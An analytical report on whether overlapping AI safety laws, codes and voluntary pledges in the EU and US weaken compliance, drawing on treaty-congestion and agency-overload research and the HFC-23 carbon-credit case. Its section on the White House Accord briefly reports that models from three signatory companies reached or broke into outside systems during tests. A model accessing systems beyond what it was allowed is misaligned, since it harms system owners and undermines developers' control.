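# Do Overlapping AI Safety Instruments Weaken Compliance with Each Other?

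## AI safety instruments now in force and the meaning of compliance

AI safety instruments are laws, treaties, codes of practice, standards and voluntary commitments that set out what governments or companies should do to limit severe harm from advanced AI. These harms include AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks, large-scale hacking, and models acting outside their developers' control. Most of these instruments date from 2023 or later. The European Union, several American states, the White House, the G7 group of rich democracies and several international summits have each produced their own, and many set similar expectations for the same companies. Two instruments overlap when the same actor would have to do the same or similar things to comply with each.

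Since the 1990s, environmental lawyers have worried that the growing number of treaties exceeds states' capacity to carry them out, a problem they call treaty congestion. The same worry now arises for AI. A company may already have to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Further requirements for such a document could make the company more careful, change nothing, or draw effort away from meeting the first.

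### What applies to one large developer

A hypothetical company in December 2026 has its headquarters in California, annual revenue above $500 million, and a model trained with enough computing power to pass every threshold in current law. It sells access to the model in Europe, New York and Illinois, and has joined every voluntary scheme open to it. A few real companies nearly fit this description.

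In Europe the company falls under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. As an EU regulation, the Act binds private companies directly, without the need for national laws. Almost no other international AI text does that, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their products, began to apply in August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations.

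The Act leaves most of the method of compliance open. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides a method that providers can use to show that they comply. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the Code measure by measure. A signatory writes a framework with risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk, and gives the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. For each model, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, writes scenarios for them, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk is unacceptable, it holds the model back or withdraws it, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It also gives independent outside evaluators access to the model. The signatory reviews its framework every twelve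 months and keeps old versions of its model documentation for ten years.

At home, the company has been subject to California's SB 53 since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law-firm briefing, describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, its main duties require large developers to publish safety frameworks, disclose transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Employees who report violations also get stronger protection. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the two classes of developer the law covers. A frontier developer is any entity that "trained or initiated the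 training" of a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has heavier duties.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of January 2027, as the news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York will require published safety frameworks and incident reports, much as California does. Illinois goes further. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) compares the three statutes, and only the Illinois one combines a framework and incident reports with an independent third-party audit. An earlier alert from the same law firm, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), dates the first of these annual audits to 2028. (All three laws also let qualifying federal standards stand in for some of their own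 duties.)

Congress has passed no comparable statute. At the federal level, the company has instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page text on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems they identify. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

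The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists those set in early December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

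Two older voluntary schemes complete the list. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they mainly promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to report publicly what their models can and cannot do and which uses suit them, and to carry out internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously. The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for that code, in which companies answer a standard questionnaire about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers.

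| Instrument | Legal force | Start | Safety framework | Model report | Incident report | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | August 2025 | Risk assessment and mitigation, but no document of that name | Yes, as technical documentation | Yes, for systemic-risk models | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, tied to the Act | July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outside evaluators |
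| California SB 53 | Binding | 1 January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | 1 January 2027 | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | January 2027 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and a roadmap | No | No | Yes |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | May 2024 | Yes | Public reporting of capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | No | External red-teaming, but no audit |
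| G7 Hiroshima reporting | Voluntary | February 2025 | Questions on risk policies | One report per company | Questions on incident handling | Questions on outside testing |

The New York and Illinois rows are based on law-firm and press summaries. A dash in these rows means that the summaries mention no such duty, which is weaker evidence that none exists than finding no mention in the statute itself.

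Safety frameworks are the most common demand. Five of the eight instruments explicitly call for one, and the other three call for something similar. Incident reports are the next most common, and almost all the demands for them are legally binding. The demands for outside scrutiny are mostly voluntary and differ more than the table suggests. The Code's evaluators examine a particular model, while the Accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. A company might satisfy both with one contract, or it might need two teams with different skills.

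At least one more instrument belongs in the table, but its text was not public when companies accepted it. In early August 2026, leading developers agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the public would not see the framework for the time being. It was still secret on 9 September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies urged the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how far the framework duplicates the Accord, which came three weeks after the letter.

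### What applies to governments

Governments have their own instruments, the weightiest of which would be a treaty, a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. A state bound by a treaty is called a party. Signing alone normally doesn't make a state a party, because most treaties also require ratification, the formal step by which a state accepts the obligations. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for example, opened for signature in September 2024. By March 2026, according to Golpayegani and colleagues, 18 countries and the European Union had signed it but none had ratified it, so at that point it had no parties and bound nobody. Treaties with parties usually have a secretariat, a permanent office that organises meetings, collects national reports and reminds states when their reports are late.

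Treaties are the exception in AI. Japan, for example, has signed the Convention, but it also adheres to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, along with 37 other members and eight non-members. It belongs to the G7, to the G20, which based its own recommendation on the OECD's, and to UNESCO, whose 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence 193 countries support. Golpayegani and colleagues collected 13 documents that supranational bodies issued between 2018 and 2025, and only the EU AI Act was a regulatory instrument.

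None of these bodies outranks the others. Political scientists call this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no agreed hierarchy. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in a 2004 article about the rules on plant genetic resources, which farming, trade and conservation treaties all covered. The term fits AI with some qualification, because some of the instruments do have an order. The G20 text derives from the OECD's, the EU Code supports the EU Act, and a future federal statute in the United States could override state laws.

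The widest count of what governments have produced comes from Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*. Researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions looked for national AI frameworks on 17 topics, from children's rights and labour protection to safety and security, so the scope is a good deal broader than severe risk. They found 197 AI-related frameworks that governments approved between November 2023 and September 2025, and 150 of those were non-binding: strategies, guidelines, white papers, principles, voluntary commitments. (The executive summary has 164 of 215. The share is 76% either way.)

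Wherever a framework covered one of the 17 topics in a country, the researchers also searched for a government-led activity that put it into practice. They found evidence of one in 55% of cases worldwide, with 66% in the Global North (here, developed economies) and 45% in the Global South.

The bar for those percentages is low. Training courses and workshops count, and 70 countries had them, but only 28 had set up an independent oversight body and 22 a system for monitoring and evaluation. The Index also counts only what governments make public, so unpublicized work scores the same as no work. Most importantly, it measures government activity, not the conduct of AI companies. The 66% figure for the North is not the share of obligations that its governments or firms meet.

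### Implementation, compliance and effectiveness

The Index measures implementation, which is the laws, staff and procedures that an actor sets up to carry out an obligation. Compliance is conduct that matches what an instrument requires. An instrument is effective if it reduces the harm it targets. People often conflate the three when they talk about "following the rules", but a claim about overlap can be true of one and false of another.

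The Accord's audit pledge illustrates the difference between implementation, compliance and effectiveness. The companies promised to work so that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The promise came after a series of disclosures that models from three of the signatories had reached outside systems during tests. Hiring an external auditor is one way to carry it out. A company implements the pledge when it sets aside a budget, decides who will deal with the auditor, and prepares the records and model access that an audit needs. It complies with the deadline if it has hired the auditor by 31 December. The pledge is effective if it leads to fewer models breaking into other people's systems.

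Any of these can occur without the others. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December without any preparation and still comply fully, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Another could spend two months building an excellent audit process, fail to agree terms with an auditor until 8 January, and miss the deadline. Break-ins could also become rarer in 2027 because developers had cut off internet access during tests, and the decline would not be evidence that the audits worked.

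A high compliance rate is weak evidence that an instrument has much effect, because an instrument can get one most easily by requiring little. A company can hardly break a pledge to "aim" to hold a board meeting, but a duty to withhold a dangerous model could force it to give up a product launch. Anyone comparing compliance across instruments must first ask how much each one requires beyond what the company would have done anyway.

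### The causal question

Overlap weakens compliance if compliance with an existing instrument, A, would be higher without an added instrument, B.

Let A be the duty to report incidents under California's SB 53, and let B be New York's RAISE Act. During 2027 someone with access to the records could observe how fully developers report to California while the New York law is also in force. Nobody can observe how they would have reported in 2027 without it. The effect of B on A is the difference between the two:

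effect of B on A = (compliance with A when B exists) − (compliance with A when B does not exist)

A negative result means that B weakens compliance with A, and a positive result means that B improves it, for instance because a team hired to meet New York's requirements also improves the company's reports to California. The second term, compliance with A without B, can't be observed directly. It has to be estimated from the same company before B applied or from a similar company that B doesn't cover.

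The number of AI safety instruments is a poor guide to compliance, partly because it depends on what is counted as a separate instrument. The EU Act and its Code could be one instrument or two, since the Code exists to show compliance with the Act. The Global Index counts the AI Act separately for each of 21 member states, and for several topics in each, so this one law accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which a topic gained binding coverage since the previous edition. The number of violations is also a poor guide, because one AI decision can breach several regulations at once, as Kyrychenko and colleagues point out. A company that hides a serious incident covered by all three states' laws would break one of those laws in 2026 but all three in 2027, even though its behaviour is the same.

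Correlations across countries mislead for a different reason. In the Index, countries of the Global North have an average of 11.1 topics under a framework, compared with 4.7 in the South, and the North also has the higher rate of implementation. This does not establish that more instruments lead to better implementation, the reverse of treaty congestion, because the two groups differ in nearly everything else that matters. In a foreword to the Index, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme attributes low implementation to infrastructure, financing, technical capacity and bargaining power. Richer states can afford both the frameworks and the staff. In a second foreword, the foundation president Vilas Dhar conjectures an effect in the opposite direction, that the pressure to turn commitments into protection may fade once nearly every government can show a commitment. The Index's data are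 compatible with both ideas and do not show which is correct.

Weak compliance can also cause overlap, since governments often add an instrument because they think the existing ones are failing. The Accord came after reports that models had broken into outside systems. If more such reports appear in 2027, their timing alone would not show that the Accord caused them. Voluntary schemes also have a selection problem, because the companies that join the most schemes may have been the most careful to begin with, or may have the most to gain from looking careful.

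The staggered start dates in the American states allow a better test than a count. California's law had been in force for a year before New York's and Illinois's took effect, and the Illinois audits begin a year after that. A researcher could compare reports to California before and after January 2027, and compare large frontier developers with those just under the revenue threshold. The test would still be rough, because only a handful of companies are large enough to matter and most of them come under the new laws on the same day. These companies knew the laws were coming and may have prepared during 2026, the baseline year, and the Accord arrived in the middle of that year. SB 53 also provides for only anonymised, aggregated public summaries of incident reports, so an outside researcher could not follow one company over time.

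The question needs separate answers for states and companies, because compliance means something different for each. A state complies with a treaty mostly by passing laws, funding agencies and submitting reports, while a company complies by testing models, writing documents and sometimes delaying a product. States often carry out AI treaties by placing new duties on companies, so good compliance by governments can increase the overlap that companies face. A state seldom pays a fine for neglecting a treaty report, but a developer can face one for ignoring SB 53. Most of the research on overlapping obligations concerns states and their treaties. States have budgets and staff quite unlike those of a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, so a finding about an overstretched environment ministry applies to such a company only if it has the same shortage.

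## How added obligations strain limited staff and attention

A new instrument can weaken compliance with an old one by taking up the time of the people who did the old work. This happens only if the new instrument creates extra work, the actor doesn't add enough staff to cover it, and the actor neglects the old duty instead of the new one. Most research on these steps concerns environmental treaties and government agencies.

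### How much of the work carries over

Suppose that an actor faces n instruments, and that each would take c days of staff time to meet on its own. Once staff have done the work for one, they can reuse a share s of it for each of the others. The first instrument then costs c days and every later one costs c(1 − s), so:

total staff-days = c[1 + (n − 1)(1 − s)]

This formula is only an illustration, and the numbers here are invented. Six instruments need 200 days each, and a three-person compliance team has 600 working days a year in total.

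| Share of work reused | Days needed for six instruments | Extra days for a seventh |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,200 | 200 |
| 40% | 800 | 120 |
| 60% | 600 | 80 |
| 80% | 400 | 40 |

If the team can't reuse any work, it has half the time it needs. If 80% of the work carries over, it has 200 days to spare, enough for five more instruments of the same kind.

Overlap alone therefore need not strain anyone. Six unrelated instruments would create far more work for this team than six overlapping ones, and an instrument that requires exactly what the company already does adds the least. Overlap adds more work when an instrument covers the same subject in a different form, such as an incident report with its own definitions, deadline and portal. Such a report looks like a duplicate but can take nearly as much work as a new duty.

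The formula leaves out timing and skill. For example, the White House Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor falls at the end of December, just before the New York and Illinois laws take effect, so a team with enough staff time over the whole year can still run short that month. Staff also aren't interchangeable. A lawyer who can rewrite a safety framework for another regulator usually can't test whether a model helps with bioweapons.

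A staff shortage also doesn't have to reduce compliance, because the team that needs 1,200 days could hire three more people. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford that, but a ministry with a frozen budget may not be able to.

### The treaty congestion thesis

In *International Environmental Law* (1993), the law professor Edith Brown Weiss gave an early account of treaty congestion that later writers built on. She counted nearly 900 international legal instruments with significant environmental provisions, compared with fewer than three dozen multilateral agreements in 1972. The figures aren't directly comparable because the 900 include non-binding texts, agreements between two countries, and agreements mainly about other subjects. *Treaty Congestion in International Environmental Law* (Hicks 1999) cites a narrower count from the UN Environment Programme, whose register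 listed 139 environmental treaties in 1989. Of these, 47 were from the 1970s and 41 from the 1980s, so by that count the pace of treaty-making had already stopped rising.

Much of Brown Weiss's evidence concerns negotiation. The climate convention alone took six two-week sessions in under sixteen months, while governments were also negotiating more than half a dozen other environmental agreements. Many countries, especially poorer ones, complained about the staff and money this took. Richer countries paid for some delegations, but a number of developing countries still sent too few people or missed sessions.

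She then extended the argument to implementation. Each treaty normally had its own secretariat, monitoring process, meetings, scientific advice and funding arrangements, and the same national administrations had to deal with all of them. She wrote that even industrialised states "show signs of being overwhelmed". She gave no figures for this, and elsewhere in the article she regretted how little data existed on whether countries carry out environmental agreements successfully. She wanted governments to run the system more efficiently and build up administrative capacity at home, but did not conclude that they should make fewer treaties.

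The complaints are good evidence that negotiations strained diplomats, but weaker evidence about compliance, because the delegates who attend climate talks are often not the officials who inspect factories or issue wildlife permits. They are stronger evidence about compliance in very small ministries, where the same people may do both jobs.

Hicks divided congestion into two kinds. Substantive congestion covers conflicts, gaps and duplication between treaties. Procedural congestion means that a state lacks the time and trained people to do everything its treaties require. She imagined a state with one hundred environmental treaties that has to file yearly reports under fifty and send delegates to meetings under all of them. She also pointed out that two treaties may require separate methods of reporting on the same natural resource. In the formula's terms, the state can reuse the facts but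 has to do the paperwork separately for each treaty.

Hicks's one real figure on procedural congestion comes from CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. Only 25 of its 104 parties (24%) submitted reports summarising their import and export certificates for 1989. That is a very low rate of compliance with a reporting duty, but it doesn't establish that other treaties caused the problem. To show that, Hicks would have needed to compare parties that had many treaties with similar parties that had few, or reporting under CITES before and after other treaties came into force. The 79 parties that did not report may have been overloaded, but they may also have had no working wildlife office or expected no penalty.

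Nearly two decades after Brown Weiss, Anton's *'Treaty Congestion' in International Environmental Law* (2012) still put the central claim cautiously: "Arguably the number of international instruments has hampered implementation." It pointed to poor coordination and a lack of capacity. Data remained scarce for years afterwards. The University of Massachusetts Boston's *Environmental Conventions Index* (2018) set out to measure how well countries implement environmental conventions because its researchers had found no systematic measure.

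### A negotiation load that levelled off

Muñoz, Thrasher and Najam measured some of the burden directly in *Measuring the Negotiation Burden of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2009), which followed ten leading environmental agreements from 1992 to 2007. The combined budget of the ten secretariats grew ninefold, from $8.18 million to $75.83 million. Counting only the most important meetings, the agreements' members met for 1,626 days in total, according to *Pardee Researchers Publish Paper in Global Environmental Politics* (2009), a summary by Boston University's Pardee Center, where the three worked.

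The load had stopped growing, however. Meetings settled at about 115 days a year and decisions at about 185 a year. (Spread evenly over the sixteen years, 1,626 days would be only 102 a year, so 115 is probably the level of the later years.)

This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of treaty congestion, in which the burden keeps rising with the number of treaties, because governments can hold the number of meeting days steady even as a treaty system matures. But a steady load that a large environment ministry can cover is still too heavy for an office of two people. The 115 days amount to 23 working weeks for these ten agreements alone, not counting preparation or minor meetings.

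Decisions also accumulate, even at a steady rate. At 185 a year, the ten agreements would produce 1,850 in a decade. Many would be routine, but some would involve new tasks for governments. Brown Weiss had predicted that the administrative burden on states would become "even more acute" as attention turned from negotiating treaties to carrying them out. A count of meeting days cannot test this prediction, because it leaves out the work officials do at home between meetings. The larger budgets belonged to the secretariats, so they don't show that national agencies gained staff.

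### What overloaded agencies neglect

Research on government agencies provides better evidence that new work displaces old. The political scientists Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach and their colleagues study policy accumulation, the tendency of governments to adopt more policies than they abolish. They call it policy triage when an overloaded agency neglects some tasks to carry out others.

The closest thing to a causal test is a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2024). In 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program to cut power plant emissions that cause acid rain. The first phase began in 1995 and covered the largest polluters, which were in only six of the EPA's ten regions. The other four regions joined in 2000, so for five years only some regional offices had the new programme to run. Personnel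 records show no significant difference in staff growth between the two groups.

Kaplaner and colleagues took 4,338 industrial sites that the EPA had inspected at least once and left out inspections that concerned only the Acid Rain Program. They used difference-in-differences, comparing how the chance of an inspection changed in the six regions with how it changed in the other four. Before 1995, the chance of an inspection moved almost in parallel in the two groups. By the third year of the programme, it had fallen by about 22.6% in the six regions relative to the others.

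Site visits fell the most. Office reviews of company data, which take less time, rose slightly but not enough to compensate. The researchers found that state and local inspectors had not taken over the work. The difference between the groups disappeared once the remaining regions also had to run the programme. It had begun to shrink a year earlier, perhaps because those regions were already preparing.

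This design supplies the comparison that Hicks's figure lacks. The older air pollution rules are the existing instrument, the Acid Rain Program is the added one, and the four later regions stand in for what would have happened without it. The comparison is imperfect because regions with the largest polluters went first, so the groups already differed. The researchers calculated how large a hidden difference in trends would have to be to make their result statistically insignificant. For the second year, a difference as large as the biggest deviation before 1995 would be enough. The third-year result is more robust because it would take a difference 1.7 times as large.

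The study also measured inspections, so it is evidence about implementation by a regulator, not about whether the uninspected plants polluted more. Most of the new work didn't duplicate existing work. The EPA had to write rules for the programme, hand out tradable emission allowances and track emissions at power plants. Little of that would have saved time on inspecting a chemical factory, so s in the formula was probably low. The result supports the claim that uncompensated new duties displace old ones, but it doesn't establish that overlapping duties do so to the same degree.

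The EPA could be unusual, because American agencies have more freedom than many European ones over how they spend their time. The published version of the study, *Administrative Overload and Policy Triage* (2025), therefore adds 28 interviews in Germany, Italy and Portugal, where triage was also a common response to overload. Interviews can show that triage happens elsewhere, but they can't measure the size of its effect.

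Added obligations strain some agencies much more than others. In *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*, Zink, Knill and Steinebach (2024) compared 16 social and environmental agencies in Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom. They drew on 140 interviews, 41 with agency staff and 99 with others who knew the agencies' work. They rated each agency's level of triage by how often it sacrificed some tasks for others and how serious the neglect was. Delaying a customer satisfaction survey would count as minor, while giving up site inspections or approving permits without really examining them would count as severe. Triage was low in seven agencies, medium in five and high in four.

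The four agencies with high levels mostly protected work that brought in money, came with outside pressure or was urgent. England's Environment Agency focused on regulation funded by company charges and cut back on responding to low-risk pollution incidents. One of its officers said there would be no site visit "unless there were dead fish floating everywhere". Italy's environmental research institute prioritized EU policies and emergencies and largely stopped doing research, which is part of its mandate. One interviewee there estimated that it neglected about 40% of its tasks. Germany's pension insurer kept paying benefits but stopped answering inquiries about personal pension accounts, although account holders have a legal right to the information.

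The number of environmental and social policies had been growing across the five countries since 1976, yet all four Danish agencies had low levels of triage. Zink and colleagues attribute the variation to three factors: whether politicians can shift the blame when implementation fails, whether an agency can obtain more resources, and how committed its staff are to making up the shortfall. Ireland's environmental regulator usually got the resources for new tasks, but two or three years late. It coped, though some permits were delayed.

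Zink and colleagues overstate their finding when they call policy growth "a necessary and sufficient condition" for triage in their sample. Seven of the 16 agencies were rated low on triage, so the claim is true only if an occasional delay counts as triage. Some of the overloaded agencies had also had budget cuts, but no agency had cuts without new duties, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the cuts. An agency that loses staff may drop old duties even if it gets no new ones.

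Merging tasks into one agency doesn't necessarily prevent overload. England's Environment Agency began as an integrated "one-stop shop" but now has to triage its tasks frequently and severely (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025, *The United Kingdom*).

### The accumulation of rules on companies

A company can usually hire more easily than a public agency, but it may still struggle to comply with many rules at once. The legal scholars J.B. Ruhl and James Salzman made this argument in *Mozart and the Red Queen* (2003), an article on the accumulation of rules in the American administrative state. In their view, the number of rules can make compliance harder even if each rule is reasonable on its own, because a company has to keep track of all of them and how they interact.

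Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, make a related criticism of American AI policy. They borrow the idea of technical debt from programming, where quick fixes make every later change harder. They say regulatory debt builds up when governments rely on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing ones that suit the new technology. They object to rules that fit badly, however many there are. They propose that Congress rework the existing rules and create a new expert agency, so adding an institution could reduce the burden.

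Figures for the cost of compliance to AI companies are mostly anecdotal. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Tanenblatt, 2026), an opinion article from the law firm Dentons' regulatory risk team, describes PerceptIn, a self-driving startup that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and paid more than $344,000 for each deployment project. That amount could sink a startup, but it is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold in the state AI laws. The figure also covers all compliance costs, so it doesn't show how much came from duplicate rules or whether PerceptIn complied less with any of them.

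Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because American companies have long had to report the same kind of event to several authorities. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. Many of these apply to a single industry, so the number of reports a company must file about one intrusion is much smaller and depends on its business.

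The best-known figures on staff time come from industry. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, told a Senate committee in 2024 that chief information security officers at its member banks spent 30% to 50% of their time on compliance and on dealing with examiners. If accurate, this is a lot of senior attention, but it covers all cyber regulation, of which duplicate reporting is only a part, and the estimate comes from a group that wants fewer rules. Some of the time may have improved security, for example if preparing for an examination led a bank to fix a weakness.

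Incident reports are more likely to overload staff than an annual total of staff time would suggest, because the engineers who know what went wrong also have to stop the attack and repair the systems. If several authorities want answers in the first few days, having a hundred spare staff-days later in the year doesn't help.

### Whether AI tools make duplication cheap

Healey and Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, accept that badly coordinated rules waste security teams' time. But they argue that harmonising the rules has never been less important, because AI will remove much of what they call the "harmonization tax", the cost of compliance tasks that do little to improve security. They expect the largest savings on duplicative and burdensome rules, and they think most of the savings do not require the most advanced AI agents.

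This extends an argument about regulation in general that O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) made in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They forecast that AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision, and argue that this should affect when governments regulate AI and what they require. Cheaper compliance would weaken the usual objection that safety rules slow innovation.

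AI can raise s in the staff-time formula by turning one company's account of an incident into six reports in six formats, and it can lower c by doing much of the drafting. How much this helps depends on how the 200 days per instrument are spent. Suppose that drafting and form-filling take 120 days, that testing, decisions and talks with regulators take the other 80, and that AI cuts the first part by 90%. Each instrument then needs 92 days, and six need 552, which fits within the team's 600 even if no work carries over between instruments. If drafting and form-filling take 80 days and everything else takes 120, each instrument needs 128 days and six need 768, so the team is overloaded again unless it can reuse some of the work.

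AI safety instruments require both kinds of work. A developer can have a model rewrite its California framework for New York, check the result against the statute and list what is missing. Frontier developers are likely to be among the first to use such tools. The EU Code of Practice also calls for evaluations and a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AI can do a growing share of the evaluations, but the final decision still takes executives' time. Six instruments with different criteria for acceptable risk could require more than one decision.

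Checking a draft report also takes time. A developer would often be using its own model to describe that model's failures, which is a good reason to have people read the draft carefully. If they don't, the company may comply by filing every report on time while fewer of its staff understand the reports, which would then do less to prevent the next incident.

Automation can also shift the burden from companies to regulators. If a company can produce six long reports with almost no effort, regulators may receive more and longer reports than their staff can read. Regulators could use AI too, but they would need the budget, the technical staff and permission to process confidential material with it. Healey and Pearl's argument is therefore strongest for paperwork inside a well-funded company. A researcher could test it by comparing how much staff time the same companies spend on the same reports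 before and after adopting the tools, and how much time regulators spend reading them.

### Staff at AI developers and regulators

None of the studies of treaties and agencies measured how much staff time AI developers or regulators spend on safety instruments. Researchers would need to know how many days each instrument takes, how much of that work can be reused for other instruments, and how many people can do the specialised parts. A company's headcount would be a poor substitute, because a developer with thousands of employees may have only a few who can design a test for dangerous biological capabilities, and those few may also be doing the company's safety research.

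External auditors could also be in short supply. The Accord's six signatories all need an external auditor by the same date, and the Illinois audits will later add to the demand. If only a few firms can audit an AI developer's controls, paying more will not quickly produce more auditors.

Regulators look more like the agencies in the triage research. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research, innovation and other policy, so fewer are available to read safety frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53, mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The EPA study suggests that if the office took on this duty without enough staff, some of its other work would suffer. The cases of the pension insurer and the Environment Agency suggest that it could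 neglect the AI reports instead, since a report about a model that almost caused harm is easy to postpone during a wildfire.

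## Gaps and conflicts between instruments

Even a well-staffed company can run into trouble when the instruments it must follow are inconsistent or incomplete. Two instruments conflict when obeying one breaches the other or works against its aim. A gap is a case that no instrument covers, often because each instrument's drafters expected another to cover it. A mismatch occurs when two instruments define the same word, such as "incident", differently.

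If a company can't obey two instruments at once, its compliance with at least one of them has to fall. Such strict conflicts are rare, and drafters often plan for them. For example, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them redact whatever another law forbids them to reveal. More often, companies can comply with both instruments even though one undermines the other's aim. Gaps don't reduce compliance either, because a company with no duty to report an event can comply without reporting it. Conflicting aims and gaps instead make the instruments less effective, while mismatches between instruments mostly add work.

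### The HFC-23 case

The best-documented conflict between two treaties concerns HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. It damages the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, phases out its use as a refrigerant. Making HCFC-22 creates a small amount of a waste gas, HFC-23. This gas doesn't harm the ozone layer, but it warms the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, according to the conversion factor used under the Kyoto Protocol. Kyoto, the 1997 climate treaty, covered only greenhouse gases that Montreal didn't control. Montreal therefore dealt with HCFC-22 and Kyoto with HFC-23, although both gases came from the same reactor.

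Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism let projects in developing countries earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the atmosphere. They sold the credits to buyers in richer countries. Burning HFC-23 cost less than €1 per credit, so a plant's profit depended mainly on how much of the gas it had to burn:

credit profit per tonne of HCFC-22 = (tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22) × 11,700 × (credit price − cost per credit)

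With a by-product rate of 3%, a credit price of €10 and a destruction cost of €1 per credit, each tonne of refrigerant produced brings the plant 351 credits and a profit of about €3,160, on top of any income from selling the refrigerant. The best-known estimates come from legal scholar Michael Wara's *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007), which estimated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. It valued the credits at up to €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million.

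The overpayment wasted money, and the credits also conflicted with the Montreal Protocol by creating an incentive to make more HCFC-22 while the protocol's parties were trying to end its use. This could happen without any country breaching the protocol, because developing countries had no binding limit on such refrigerants until 2013. That limit was based on their production and consumption in 2009 and 2010, so any extra output the credits encouraged in those years could also have raised the limit.

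In *Perverse Incentives under the Clean Development Mechanism* (2011), carbon market researcher Lambert Schneider looked for signs of this in the plants' monitoring data. Some plants generated less HFC-23 during periods when they couldn't earn credits for it, and more once they could. This suggests that the credits may have encouraged plants to generate more HFC-23, but the by-product rate also varies with equipment and operating conditions.

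Stronger evidence comes from Russia, where plants earned credits under a separate Kyoto scheme with weaker oversight. In *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (2015), Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another potent greenhouse gas. Every project increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the extra gas.

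The Clean Development Mechanism had safeguards against this from early on. Only plants that had operated for several years between 2000 and 2004 qualified, and the rules capped the refrigerant output and the by-product rate that counted towards credits. A plant couldn't profit from expanding beyond its old output, but it could still gain by producing up to the cap when demand for the refrigerant was weak. In 2011 the mechanism's board cut the maximum by-product rate from 3% to 1%. The European Union, the main buyer, barred the credits from its carbon market starting in 2013.

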